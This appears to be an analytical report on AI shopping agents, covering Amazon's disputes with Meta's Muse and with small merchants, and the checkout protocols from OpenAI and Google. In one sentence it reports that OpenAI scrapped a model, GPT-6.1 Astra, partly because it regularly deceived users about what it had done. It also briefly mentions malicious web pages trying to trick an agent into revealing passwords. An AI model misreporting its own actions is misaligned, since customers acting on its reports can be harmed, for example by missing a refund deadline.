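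Protecting its relationship with customers is a plausible motive for Amazon to offer its own assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, frames the dispute as being over who owns that relationship when an agent does the buying. If a family asks Muse for everything it needs, Muse learns that a baby is on the way, while Amazon only receives an order for nappies. Muse could also send the next order to Walmart without the family noticing much difference.

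Amazon's dealings with merchants suggest that it understands this concern. In Amazon's March 2026 announcement of the Shop Direct expansion, Amanda Doerr, its vice president of core shopping, promised merchants that they could "maintain their customer relationships".

Doerr also told Modern Retail, in *Amazon expands AI-powered Shop Direct program* (2026), that she wanted Amazon to be "a trusted first place" for customers to start shopping, and that she wanted her shopping agent to know about all the products in the world, "not just a subset from one store". This is a good reason both to build Shop Direct and to use an outside agent, and it fits poorly with Jassy's view that people will mainly want agents that belong to the retailers they like.

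### Retailers who never signed up

Amazon introduced Shop Direct in February 2025 and announced a test of Buy for Me that April. By March 2026 Shop Direct listed more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, some of whom did not know they were included. Buy for Me could purchase tens of millions of those products.

Angie Chua, who runs the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in Palm Springs, California, had avoided selling on Amazon since she founded the company in 2016. In late December 2025 she noticed strange orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Several were for out-of-stock or discontinued products, so she had to cancel orders and issue refunds. Amazon had also used a photograph of a pair of trousers to illustrate one of her vinyl stickers. In Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026), Chua said Amazon had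 "turned us into drop shippers for them, against our will". A drop shipper sends out goods that another business has sold.

Chua posted a video about the listings on 28 December, and other owners searched for their own products. Amanda Stewart of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing company in Utah, found her catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon. She had received around 16 Buy for Me orders since November and had shipped some before she realised where they came from. One of the brands she stocks forbids its retailers to sell on Amazon, and Stewart had to assure the brand that she had not broken the agreement.

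Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, sells to shops at wholesale prices through a password-protected part of her website, where buyers must provide a certificate to avoid sales tax. She said she bought one of those wholesale products through Buy for Me anyway. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe the tax, and her retail customers might ask why they were paying more.

Other sellers described similar errors. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery shop in Virginia, received orders for a stress ball it does not sell, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*.

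Sarah Burzio, who also sells stationery, told Bloomberg Law that the mysterious orders did not worry her at first because "We were getting customers" (*Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*, 2026). Then people began to complain that Amazon's listings did not always match the products.

Chua's online survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent. That is tiny compared with 400,000 merchants, but it doesn't measure how common the problem was, because only people who heard about the survey could answer it and merchants who had not noticed the listings had nothing to report. Still, far more brands complained than the handful whose owners spoke to reporters.

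### Amazon's reply

Amazon said it was testing both programmes, had received positive feedback, and wanted to help businesses reach new customers and make more sales. A spokesperson told GeekWire that participation was optional and that businesses could leave at any time by emailing Amazon, which would remove them promptly (*Why some independent brands are upset with Amazon’s new ‘Buy for Me’*, 2026). Chua emailed to leave, but she said incomplete listings with jumbled titles remained after Amazon told her it had taken her products down.

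Amazon responded to the errors by saying that it checks that a product is in stock and the price is right, and that it doesn't generate AI images of other brands' products. It says the information comes from merchants' websites, though Amazon may modify it for display. Its checks evidently failed for some of the products Chua no longer sold.

In answers to merchants' questions, quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores*, Amazon also says it creates an email address for each order and forwards messages between merchant and customer, though it may filter out duplicate promotional emails. It says it forbids using information from Buy for Me transactions to decide which products to source for its own store, how many to stock or what to charge. That should ease the fear that Amazon will use a small brand's orders to compete with that brand. The promise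 does not mention advertising, which the critic Marieke van Bruggen had named as a purpose of the programme.

Opting out of Buy for Me apparently also meant leaving Shop Direct, which only sends customers to the merchant's own site. This was a further difficulty for merchants who liked the traffic but did not want Amazon placing orders.

In March 2026 Amazon began letting merchants supply their catalogue, prices and stock through companies that already manage such data for them. Doerr said this gave Amazon complete data directly from merchants, so it did not have to gather the information from public web pages. Amazon charged no commission on the sales at that point, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales*. Kaziukėnas still doubted the value to merchants. Amazon said it had referred customers to merchants' sites millions of times, but it cannot track whether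 people who follow a Shop Direct link go on to buy.

The data feeds also weaken Jassy's complaint about inaccurate outside agents. Amazon's software made the same kinds of mistakes when it worked from other stores' public pages, and Amazon responded by getting data directly from the stores. It could offer Meta or OpenAI a similar feed.

### Whether the practice fits the principle

Amazon's practice fits its principle in some respects. It labels the listings as coming from other stores, and merchants can tell from the email addresses that Amazon placed an order. It also agrees to remove businesses that object. Meta, by contrast, declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon's store from Muse.

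But merchants can identify Amazon from the email address only after an order has arrived, and Stewart's experience shows that a busy owner can easily miss it. Amazon did not seek permission beforehand from the merchants who complained. A business can't decide whether to participate in a programme it has never heard of, so treating its silence as consent is a very generous reading of Hendrickson's rule.

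How Amazon chooses the products makes this worse. Shop Direct is meant to show products that Amazon's store does not sell, and some of their makers deliberately chose not to sell there. Chua and Stewart had already made that choice, but then had to find out about the programme and refuse again.

One seller, in a post reproduced by Artisans Cooperative, likened Buy for Me to the delivery app DoorDash adding small restaurants without their permission. This turns Hendrickson's comparison against Amazon, because her version holds only if the delivery app asks first. Emi Moon, who owns the art brand Peachie Kei, wanted Amazon to ask first too, and called for the programmes to be "opt-in versus opt-out".

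Amazon can also do much more than small online stores about an unwanted agent. It can detect many such agents, block them and take their makers to court. Shopify, whose software runs many small stores, has added a default policy on robots and agents to its merchants' sites to discourage unauthorised scraping. Shopify stores were still among those that reported unwanted listings, and their owners had to search Amazon for their own products and send an email.

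Amazon could remove most of the inconsistency by listing only merchants that have agreed to take part, and the data feeds give it a practical way to do so. That would make Shop Direct smaller, at least for a while. In March 2026, Amazon was still telling merchants to opt out if they did not want to be included.

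## The case for agents that can shop at any store

In November 2025, after Amazon demanded that Comet stop shopping on its site, Perplexity's spokesman Jesse Dwyer compared Amazon to a shop that lets customers hire a personal shopper only if that person works for the shop. He said such a person is really a sales associate. The Verge's report, reproduced in techyes.pages.dev's *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*, also quotes a post in which Perplexity argued that Amazon "should love this" because easier shopping would mean more sales and happier customers. Perplexity claimed that Amazon cared more about showing people ads, sponsored results and upsells.

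Amazon compares outside agents to food delivery apps, treating them as other businesses that need the store's agreement. In Dwyer's comparison, an agent is the customer's own helper, and the store has no more say over it than over which friends the customer shops with. Much of the argument depends on which comparison fits better.

### What the shopper gains

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a good example of an agent taking the shopper's side. A customer bought a television a few weeks ago, and it is now on sale for $300 less. The agent notices, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the customer approves. The store loses $300 if it grants the refund, so it has little reason to build an assistant that suggests asking for one.

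An outside agent can also look for the same product at several stores. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told CBS News (*Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026) that he expected more people to hand over cumbersome tasks such as comparing deals across sites. People already compare prices themselves for expensive items such as a pushchair, but few would spend twenty minutes doing so for a pack of batteries. If an agent does the comparing, even a small saving may be worthwhile.

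Amazon's assistant is a poor substitute for an agent that can shop at any store. Shop Direct is meant only for products missing from Amazon's store, so it isn't designed to show customers that another store has the same pushchair for $40 less.

The companies also argue that customers are entitled to choose their own tools. In Neely's (2026) paraphrase in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge), Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by saying that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. On this view, an agent that logs in with the customer's permission and buys what the customer asked for does only what the customer could have done by hand.

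Some digital-rights groups support part of this argument. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University joined the American Civil Liberties Union and its Northern California affiliate in a brief urging the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer crime laws. Jake Karr, a lawyer at the institute, said these laws should not penalise "tools that automate a user's access to their own information". His concern extends to journalists and researchers who study online platforms, and he said it did not depend on anyone's opinion of Perplexity or AI.

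Karr claims only that using an outside agent should not count as hacking, which is a narrower claim than the companies make. A store could accept it and still ban agents in its terms of use. Whether Amazon has the right to do so is a separate legal question.

Whether an outside agent works for the shopper also depends on how its maker earns money. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Meta would then earn nothing when Muse advised someone to keep their old television. If some stores paid a larger cut, Meta would also have a reason to steer people towards them. Dwyer's complaint about the sales associate could eventually apply to Muse too. OpenAI charges users for Dots, which gives the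 company less reason to push a purchase.

### Muse, Comet, Dots and Google's agents

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and most of what it does is free. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) connects it to an essay in which Zuckerberg promised everyone an agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf". Shopping is one of many jobs it can do, along with sending emails and booking travel.

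Each Muse runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer created in software on Meta's cloud servers, with its own browser. Someone who wants a pushchair can describe it and close the app. Muse can then visit stores, fill in forms and ask for approval before it buys anything. It pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a one-time card number to hide the real one. Link also covers eligible purchases against loss, damage and later price drops.

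Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a second agent, Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. Sentinel must approve everything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. Users can also see a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

Comet works in the browser the customer is already using. If the customer has logged in to Amazon, the assistant can search and buy in that account. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon's main complaint was that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for a real person. A federal judge sided with Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court has since lifted the judge's order, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with Comet's help.

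OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. Like Muse, each dot has its own cloud computer and can keep working while its user is away. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams, according to OpenAI's Japanese-language launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Dots focus more on office work than Muse does. When the journalist Casey Newton tested a dot, it turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and helped complete an insurance form.

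*OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that at first only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans could use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Dots launched on the model GPT-6 Astra. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. That would be a serious fault in a shopping agent, because a customer who wrongly believes the agent has returned a television may miss the refund deadline.

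Google's shopping agents depend more on merchants' cooperation. In November 2025 Google introduced a feature in the United States that tracks a product's price and, when the price falls far enough, offers to buy the product from a participating merchant with the shopper's Google Pay details. Walmart also sells through Google's Gemini assistant. According to Neely, Google has enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout automatically. Amazon's Buy for Me also includes merchants by default.

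### Ordinary pages and store connections

An agent can reach a store either by operating the pages the store made for people or by using a connection the store provides for software.

An agent that operates ordinary web pages can in principle shop at any online store, because the store does not have to do anything to make this possible. To buy a kettle, for example, the agent loads the store's website, types "kettle" into the search bar, reads the results and opens a few product pages. It then adds a kettle to the cart, logs in, enters an address and pays.

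This method is also easy to disrupt. The agent has to work out which of several prices on a page the customer will pay, and a redesigned checkout may confuse it. Many sites also use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to let people through and keep software out. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, describes agents encountering such checks even at Walmart, which has a partnership with Meta.

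When an agent uses a store's own connection, it sends a structured request that might contain a product number, a quantity and a postcode. The store's computers reply with the price, stock level and delivery date, and the agent can place the order with a second message. The agent doesn't have to interpret a page, so it is much less likely to get the price wrong. The store can also require the agent to identify itself.

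The store decides what the connection can do, which is a drawback for the shopper. The store could leave out some products, put sponsored ones first, charge the agent's maker or switch the connection off. A connection also exists only where a store has agreed to build one. An agent that can shop at any store must therefore be able to use ordinary web pages, even though connections are more reliable.

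Meta's Muse can open websites in its own browser, and Meta has also made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, according to a Verge report excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Shopify has also opened its merchants' stores to agents. ClawBeat reports that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses. If enough stores adopted it, agents would not need to click through pages as often.

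For now, stores differ in what they let agents do. An August 2026 audit by the security company Billions Network found that Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out, and that Target sometimes blocked them by accident. The audit predates Muse, so Gap's position may have changed with its Meta agreement. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), which excerpts a CNBC report describing the audit, also mentions blocks or limits at eBay, Kohl's and United Airlines.

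### How many people use Muse

Ortutay ended a report on the launch by asking whether people would use Muse. Two weeks later, Muse was the top app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Herrera calls it Meta's biggest consumer AI hit so far.

Zuckerberg has said that shopping is the most common use of Muse. According to his October figures, about a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and they spend an average of $200 per order. That would be around 2.5 million people, and if each had placed one order, they would have spent about $500 million, or roughly 0.15% of what Americans spend online in three months. Meta has not said how many orders they placed, so the real total could be several times larger.

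Meta reported these numbers itself, and people who set up a free app may not use it regularly. Amazon's count of more than 400 million users for its own assistant is also generous, since it presumably includes anyone who has asked one question. Bain estimated in November that purchases by all agents made up 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value.

Muse's growth is still remarkable for an agent that was less than two months old and could not shop at Amazon for most of that time. It shows that many people are willing to try an outside agent, but not yet that they will buy through one regularly.

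### How Amazon blocked Muse

Meta's agent Muse could use Amazon's store from the day it was released, although Amazon says Meta never told it about this. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon told Bloomberg that it began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September, twelve days after the release.

People who sent Muse to Amazon that weekend began to see a pop-up message that said, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use." It also said that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions. The message did not name Muse or accuse the customer of hacking.

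Websites usually use a public file called robots.txt to list the automated programs they do not want and the pages those programs should avoid. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that the file was no use against Muse because a site has to list each program by the name it gives when it visits, and Muse gave no name that Amazon could list. Software can also ignore the file, so Amazon would have needed another way to enforce the ban even if Muse had given one.

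The block did not deter other businesses. Two days later, Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Shopify had welcomed Muse. Amazon's block was still in place on 25 November, when the two companies were discussing a deal to end it.

### Amazon's charges and Meta's answers

Amazon made five specific complaints about Muse. Constantin reports that Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment. Apart from Meta's general point about turning away customers, the closest thing to a reply is what it had already published at the launch.

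| Amazon's charge | What Meta has said |
|---|---|
| Meta gave no notice that Muse would use the store | No answer |
| Muse does not identify itself while browsing | No answer |
| Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials | Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them |
| Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts | No direct answer; Meta says it keeps each user's data on that user's virtual machine and away from its ad systems |
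| Muse bypasses Amazon's personalisation | No direct answer; Meta says Muse remembers what matters to each user |

The complaint about notice is the weakest if Muse is the customer's own tool, since browser makers don't ask every store for permission first. The complaint is stronger if Muse is a shopping service that Meta runs for profit, and Meta's plan to take a cut of transactions makes Muse look more like one.

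Meta's silence on identification is harder to defend. An agent could identify itself to the store without complicating the customer's purchase, and the store would then know whom to contact if something went wrong. Meta does have a practical reason to hesitate, because a store can easily block an agent that gives its name. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live information for people using ChatGPT, identifies itself, and Amazon had already used its name to tell it to stay out. Amazon added the program to the list in its robots.txt file in November 2025, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025).

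Amazon and Meta disagree less about passwords than they first appear to, though TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Amazon's account as partly at odds with Meta's assurances. Meta agrees that it stores customers' passwords, including those they type into Muse's browser themselves, and denies only that the AI model can see them. Hiding passwords from the model should help if a malicious web page tries to trick Muse into revealing one, but a copy of the customer's Amazon password would still be on a computer that Meta runs.

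Meta plans to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This wording implies that Meta could access the current version, so Amazon's concern about stored credentials is reasonable, even if Meta has never misused them.

Whether the charge of scraping is fair depends on what Muse does with the pages it opens. An agent has to read a customer's order history to reorder their usual dog food, and the customer is entitled to see that history. Copying years of orders to build a profile would be different. Meta says it does not share users' conversations or the data on their virtual machines with its ad systems. It also says people can opt out of having their interactions used to train its AI models, which suggests it uses them by default. Neither company has published enough to show what Muse collected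 from Amazon accounts.

Amazon's last complaint is that agents recommend products without using the customer's shopping history. Their suggestions may well be worse for someone who always buys the same brand of coffee. But Muse might have access to messages in which the customer says they have just given up caffeine, which Amazon could not learn from their orders. Customers who find Amazon's recommendations more useful can go back to its app, so the complaint is a better reason to offer Alexa for Shopping than to block Muse.

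### Which other agents Amazon shuts out

TechSpot reported on 25 September 2026 that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. The site gave no source, and OpenAI had not yet launched Dots. The report may refer to Amazon's earlier measures against the two companies' crawlers, programs that collect web pages, often in bulk.

In August 2025 Amazon added rules against six more AI crawlers to its robots.txt file, including ones from Google, Meta, Huawei and Mistral, according to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who noticed the change, thought Amazon wanted to stop AI companies from training models on its data. The rules against OpenAI's crawlers followed in November. A rule against collecting pages does not by itself stop an agent from making a purchase.

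The evidence is better for some of the newer agents. In October 2026, users reported that Dots, Instinct (an agent people reach by text message) and Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) could not use Amazon. CNBC later reported that Amazon had prevented Grok from placing orders. Musk responded by suggesting he might start a competitor to Amazon.

Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that sites may block agents for security reasons, mistake them for scrapers or exclude them deliberately. To the shopper, any of these can look like a failure of the agent itself, so users' reports don't always show whether a site banned the agent or blocked it by accident.

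In early December 2026, the main agents stood as follows.

| Agent | Position at Amazon | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Blocked since 20 September; talks under way in late November | Strong: Amazon confirmed the block |
| Comet | No longer under the March court order, but Amazon is still suing Perplexity | Strong: court records |
| Grok | Unable to place orders since October | Fairly strong: users' reports and CNBC |
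| Dots | Reportedly unable to use the store | Moderate: users' reports |
| Instinct | Reportedly unable to use the store | Moderate: users' reports |
| Google's agents | Rules against Google's crawlers; a block on its shopping agents is unconfirmed | Weak: one report without a source |

In late November, CNBC described Amazon as "walling off its site entirely". That description fits most of the table and Amazon's statement that it applies the same policy to every outside agent.

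Other companies also restrict AI agents. Delta Air Lines stops them from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only those whose makers pay for its data. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. A bank has a stronger case for blocking agents than a store does, because a mistaken transfer can cost someone their savings, while a customer can usually return a mistaken purchase.

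Amazon's absence matters more to a shopping agent than the absence of most other stores. Someone who asks Muse for the cheapest pushchair still has to check Amazon themselves to be confident in the answer, which takes away much of the convenience. Some people will check and buy at Amazon, but others will accept whatever Muse finds at Walmart or Best Buy without seeing Amazon's price, and Amazon will lose those sales.

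## The case for retailers selling through outside agents

When an agent can't shop at Amazon, the sale may go to Walmart or to one of the millions of smaller businesses that run their shops on Shopify. Walmart and Shopify have both chosen to work with outside agents. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI, product and design, gives the basic reason in Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026): "Shopping can start anywhere now, whether that's Walmart or a question in ChatGPT." Walmart wants its vacuum cleaners to be among the answers when people ask a chatbot which one to buy.

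According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them research products there. A small brand that wants to reach that many people has usually had to sell on Amazon or pay for advertising. Chatbots give it another option, which may appeal to owners like Angie Chua, who chose to keep her stationery off Amazon. Mani Fazeli, a vice president at Shopify, says that ChatGPT users who find a Shopify merchant's product pay in the merchant's own online store, "with the merchant's brand front and center".

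Retailers that take part early can also influence the rules. Google developed its standard for agent purchases with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, as Google's *Under the Hood* explains. Walmart set its own rules when it opened its site to outside agents in October 2026, requiring them to use its gateway and accept its terms. A small shop that blocks agents gets no such influence. Amazon, however, is big enough to block Muse and still have Meta negotiate with it.

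Walmart still backs its own agent, Sparky. Its chief executive, John Furner, told analysts on 19 November 2026 that US use of Sparky had more than doubled in a year and that customers who used it had 40% larger baskets, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Gelonghui's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026). The larger baskets may simply reflect that people with long shopping lists are more likely to use Sparky. Walmart has also put Sparky inside ChatGPT, so it can serve customers who never open the Walmart app.

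### Which retailers have less to lose

Outside agents are a bigger risk for a store that earns a lot from advertising and already has most of its potential customers. For example, suppose a small lamp shop earns $5 on each order and nothing from advertising, while a large marketplace earns $5 on each order plus $2 from sellers whose adverts the customer sees while browsing. Each then receives 100 orders through an agent that ignores adverts.

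If ten of those orders come from new customers, the lamp shop gains $50 and loses nothing on the other 90, which it would have received anyway. The marketplace also gains $50 but loses $180 in advertising revenue. It would need at least 29 of every 100 orders to come from new customers to gain overall. New customers here include those who would have gone to a rival if the marketplace had blocked their agent, so whether the marketplace gains depends partly on how attached people are to their agents.

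Shopify is in a similar position to the lamp shop. Merchants sold $119.1 billion of goods through its software in the third quarter of 2026, and Shopify's revenue was $3.7 billion, according to *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026). Subscription plans brought in about $230 million a month, less than a fifth of the quarter's revenue. Most of the rest probably rises and falls with merchants' sales, so Shopify benefits from an extra order whether the customer came from Google, Instagram or a chatbot.

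Walmart is harder to classify. More than 150 million customers visit its stores or website every week, and *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) describes a strategic shift towards online sales, memberships and advertising. Walmart therefore has some of the same income to protect as Amazon. But it also competes on low prices and fills more than 80% of its US online orders from its stores, which speeds up delivery. Those advantages should still count when an agent compares retailers. Walmart's US online sales grew 23% in the third quarter, though it has not said how much of that growth came from agents.

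### A sale through the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for the messages that an AI agent and a store exchange during a purchase, in September 2025. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now also lists Meta as a creator of the standard.

In an example in OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a customer in San Francisco buys a $3 item. The description of the sale below also draws on other parts of OpenAI's documentation.

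1. The merchant sends OpenAI a product feed, a file that lists each product's description, price, stock and pictures. OpenAI recommends sending the whole file once a day and updating it in between.
2. The customer finds the item in ChatGPT and decides to buy it. ChatGPT sends the merchant's computers the product number and the delivery address. They send back a cart with the $3 item, 30 cents of tax and $1 for standard delivery, for a total of $4.30.
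3. The customer switches to express delivery, which costs $5. ChatGPT passes on the change, and the merchant's computers return a new total of $8.30.
4. The customer presses "Buy". OpenAI sends the payment details to the merchant's payment company, which returns a payment token, a code that stands in for the card. The token expires and has a maximum charge based on the order, so a thief could not use it to buy a television.
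5. ChatGPT gives the token to the merchant. The merchant accepts or declines the order, charges the customer through its usual payment company and returns a confirmation, which the customer sees in the chat.
6. The merchant sends the parcel and notifies ChatGPT when the order's status changes, for example after a refund.

The merchant remains the "merchant of record", the business that sells the goods and takes the customer's money. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* explains that the merchant's name appears on the customer's card statement. The merchant also must handle refunds and chargebacks, which are card payments that a customer disputes and the bank reverses. If a customer returns a lamp because they misunderstood ChatGPT's description of it, the merchant handles the return.

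ChatGPT might show an outdated price if the merchant has not updated its feed, but the final total comes from the merchant's computers, and the customer sees it before paying. The protocol is poorly suited to complicated orders. Each checkout allows only one delivery address and one delivery option, so a customer sending presents to three relatives at different addresses has to check out three times.

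### Google's Universal Commerce Protocol

Google announced a similar standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026. It covers product searches and purchases in Google's Gemini assistant and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search. As with OpenAI's protocol, the merchant's computers exchange structured messages with the agent, and the merchant remains the seller. The customer pays on Google with a card stored in Google Wallet.

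Google also offers an "embedded option", which lets a retailer keep its own customised checkout. That could suit a furniture shop that needs to ask whether a sofa will fit up the stairs, which a standard form might not ask.

Google says its older agentic checkout feature buys things directly on the merchant's website, while the protocol connects the agent to the merchant's own systems. Merchants first got a central guide to the new protocol-based checkout on 2 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google's UCP checkout help page is finally here*.

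Several retailers support both Google's and OpenAI's protocols. Target and Wayfair helped Google develop its protocol, Best Buy and Home Depot have endorsed it, and all four send product data to ChatGPT through OpenAI's. Supporting both takes more work but makes a retailer less dependent on either company.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

The first major use of OpenAI's protocol was Instant Checkout, which let people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. It started on 29 September 2025 with US sellers on Etsy. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow soon. Customers could buy only one item at a time, though OpenAI planned to add carts with several items.

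Walmart joined in November 2025 with about 200,000 products, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Danker told WIRED in March 2026 that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was only a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for those that required a click through to Walmart's website.

Walmart did not publish the rates themselves, and the comparison was not a controlled experiment. People who click through to a store may already be more serious about buying. The products may also have differed, since only part of Walmart's range was available in the chat. Still, a threefold gap is large, and Walmart had little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own project. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* calls the gap one of the first hard figures a major retailer had disclosed about this kind of selling.

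EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* reports that only about a dozen Shopify merchants went live during the whole test. The trade blog also infers from OpenAI's failure to build a system for collecting state sales taxes that volumes stayed small. This is weak evidence, because under the protocol the merchant calculates and charges the tax.

OpenAI abandoned this version of Instant Checkout in March 2026, about six months after launching it. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says the feature was not flexible enough and that merchants would now use their own checkouts. Retail Insight Network's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* quotes a spokesperson as saying that purchases could happen "more seamlessly" in retailers' apps inside ChatGPT. In September 2025, OpenAI had described paying without leaving the chat as seamless.

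Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own app inside ChatGPT. Customers can link their Walmart accounts, use Walmart's loyalty programme and pay through its payment system. Etsy also began work on an app. Its spokesperson told Modern Retail (2026) that an app would give Etsy more control than Instant Checkout's template, and that Etsy hoped to use it to highlight its sellers and the original items they make.

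The failure of Instant Checkout is weak evidence against agents such as Muse. In Instant Checkout, the customer still chose the product, confirmed the details and pressed the button, so the chatbot saved them only a visit to a website. Walmart customers also could not fill a cart, as they could on Walmart's own site. An agent that compares five stores and fills in all the forms saves far more effort. Walmart evidently did not give up on agents, because seven months later it opened its whole site to them.

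### The terms on offer in late 2026

By late 2026, a US retailer could sell through OpenAI's and Google's assistants in several ways.

| Way of selling | Where the customer pays | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Product listings in ChatGPT | The retailer's own website | The retailer supplies product data; Shopify supplies it for its merchants |
| A retailer's app in ChatGPT | In Walmart's case, through its own payment system | The retailer designs the app |
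| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | The retailer's website | OpenAI takes no cut for now; limited at launch to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro |
| Google's protocol | Gemini or AI Mode | The retailer remains the seller |

Google's programme may still be small. According to Google's undated *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center*, only pilot merchants in the United States can use the tools for setting up the connection.

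OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, bringing payment back to ChatGPT in a different form. An agent fills the cart, and the customer reviews the items and total, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

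A shop can accept such a payment with its existing systems, without building the connection that Instant Checkout required, but it has to allow the agent onto its website. OpenAI warns that some websites may block agents by accident and that fraud checks may reject legitimate orders. It has published a guide for businesses on letting ChatGPT's agents through their firewalls and is working with several fraud-prevention companies.

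OpenAI has also kept working on the stages of shopping before checkout. On 10 November it introduced Business Hub, where verified companies can manage their profiles, including catalogues and prices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) also describes Business Agents, which answer questions about a company's products and were initially available only to some online businesses in the United States.

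There is little public evidence of how much retailers sell through outside agents. Shopify said that AI searches led to 3.3 times as many orders in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but it called the starting point small and gave no number. If AI searches had produced one in a thousand orders a year earlier, that growth would bring them to only about three in a thousand.

### Customer data

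A retailer that sells through an outside agent may learn less about its customers, which reportedly worries Amazon's executives too. With Instant Checkout, OpenAI gave merchants only the information they needed to complete an order. A lamp shop selling on its own website can see which lamps a customer looks at and perhaps suggest a matching shade.

Retailers have dealt with this mainly by taking back control of checkout. The Keyword points out that when customers pay on the merchant's own site, the merchant keeps access to their data and saved payment methods and can stay in touch after the sale. Walmart's app also links the customer's ChatGPT session to a Walmart account. Google promises merchants control over their customer relationships and data too, even though its customers pay on Google.

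These arrangements don't give the retailer the earlier conversation, in which the customer explained what they wanted and why. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* argues that without a checkout, ChatGPT simply refers people to shops, as search engines always have. On that view, retailers lose nothing they had before. But a shopper who types "nursery lamp" into Google still has to choose a lamp, often on a shop's website. If they discuss lamps with ChatGPT for ten minutes first, they may have chosen one before they reach the shop.

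### Fees

OpenAI charged merchants what it called a small fee on each completed Instant Checkout purchase. It said the fee did not affect customers' prices or ChatGPT's product results. It takes no cut of Wallet purchases "for now". Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions.

Even a modest fee matters if most of the orders would have come anyway. If an AI company charged the lamp shop $1 on every agent order, the shop would benefit only if more than 20 of every 100 agent orders were new. It would also have to compare the fee with what it pays to win customers elsewhere, such as Amazon's commission or the price of Google adverts. A shop that spends $3 on advertising for each order might be happy to pay $1 for an agent order.

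### Dependence on the AI companies

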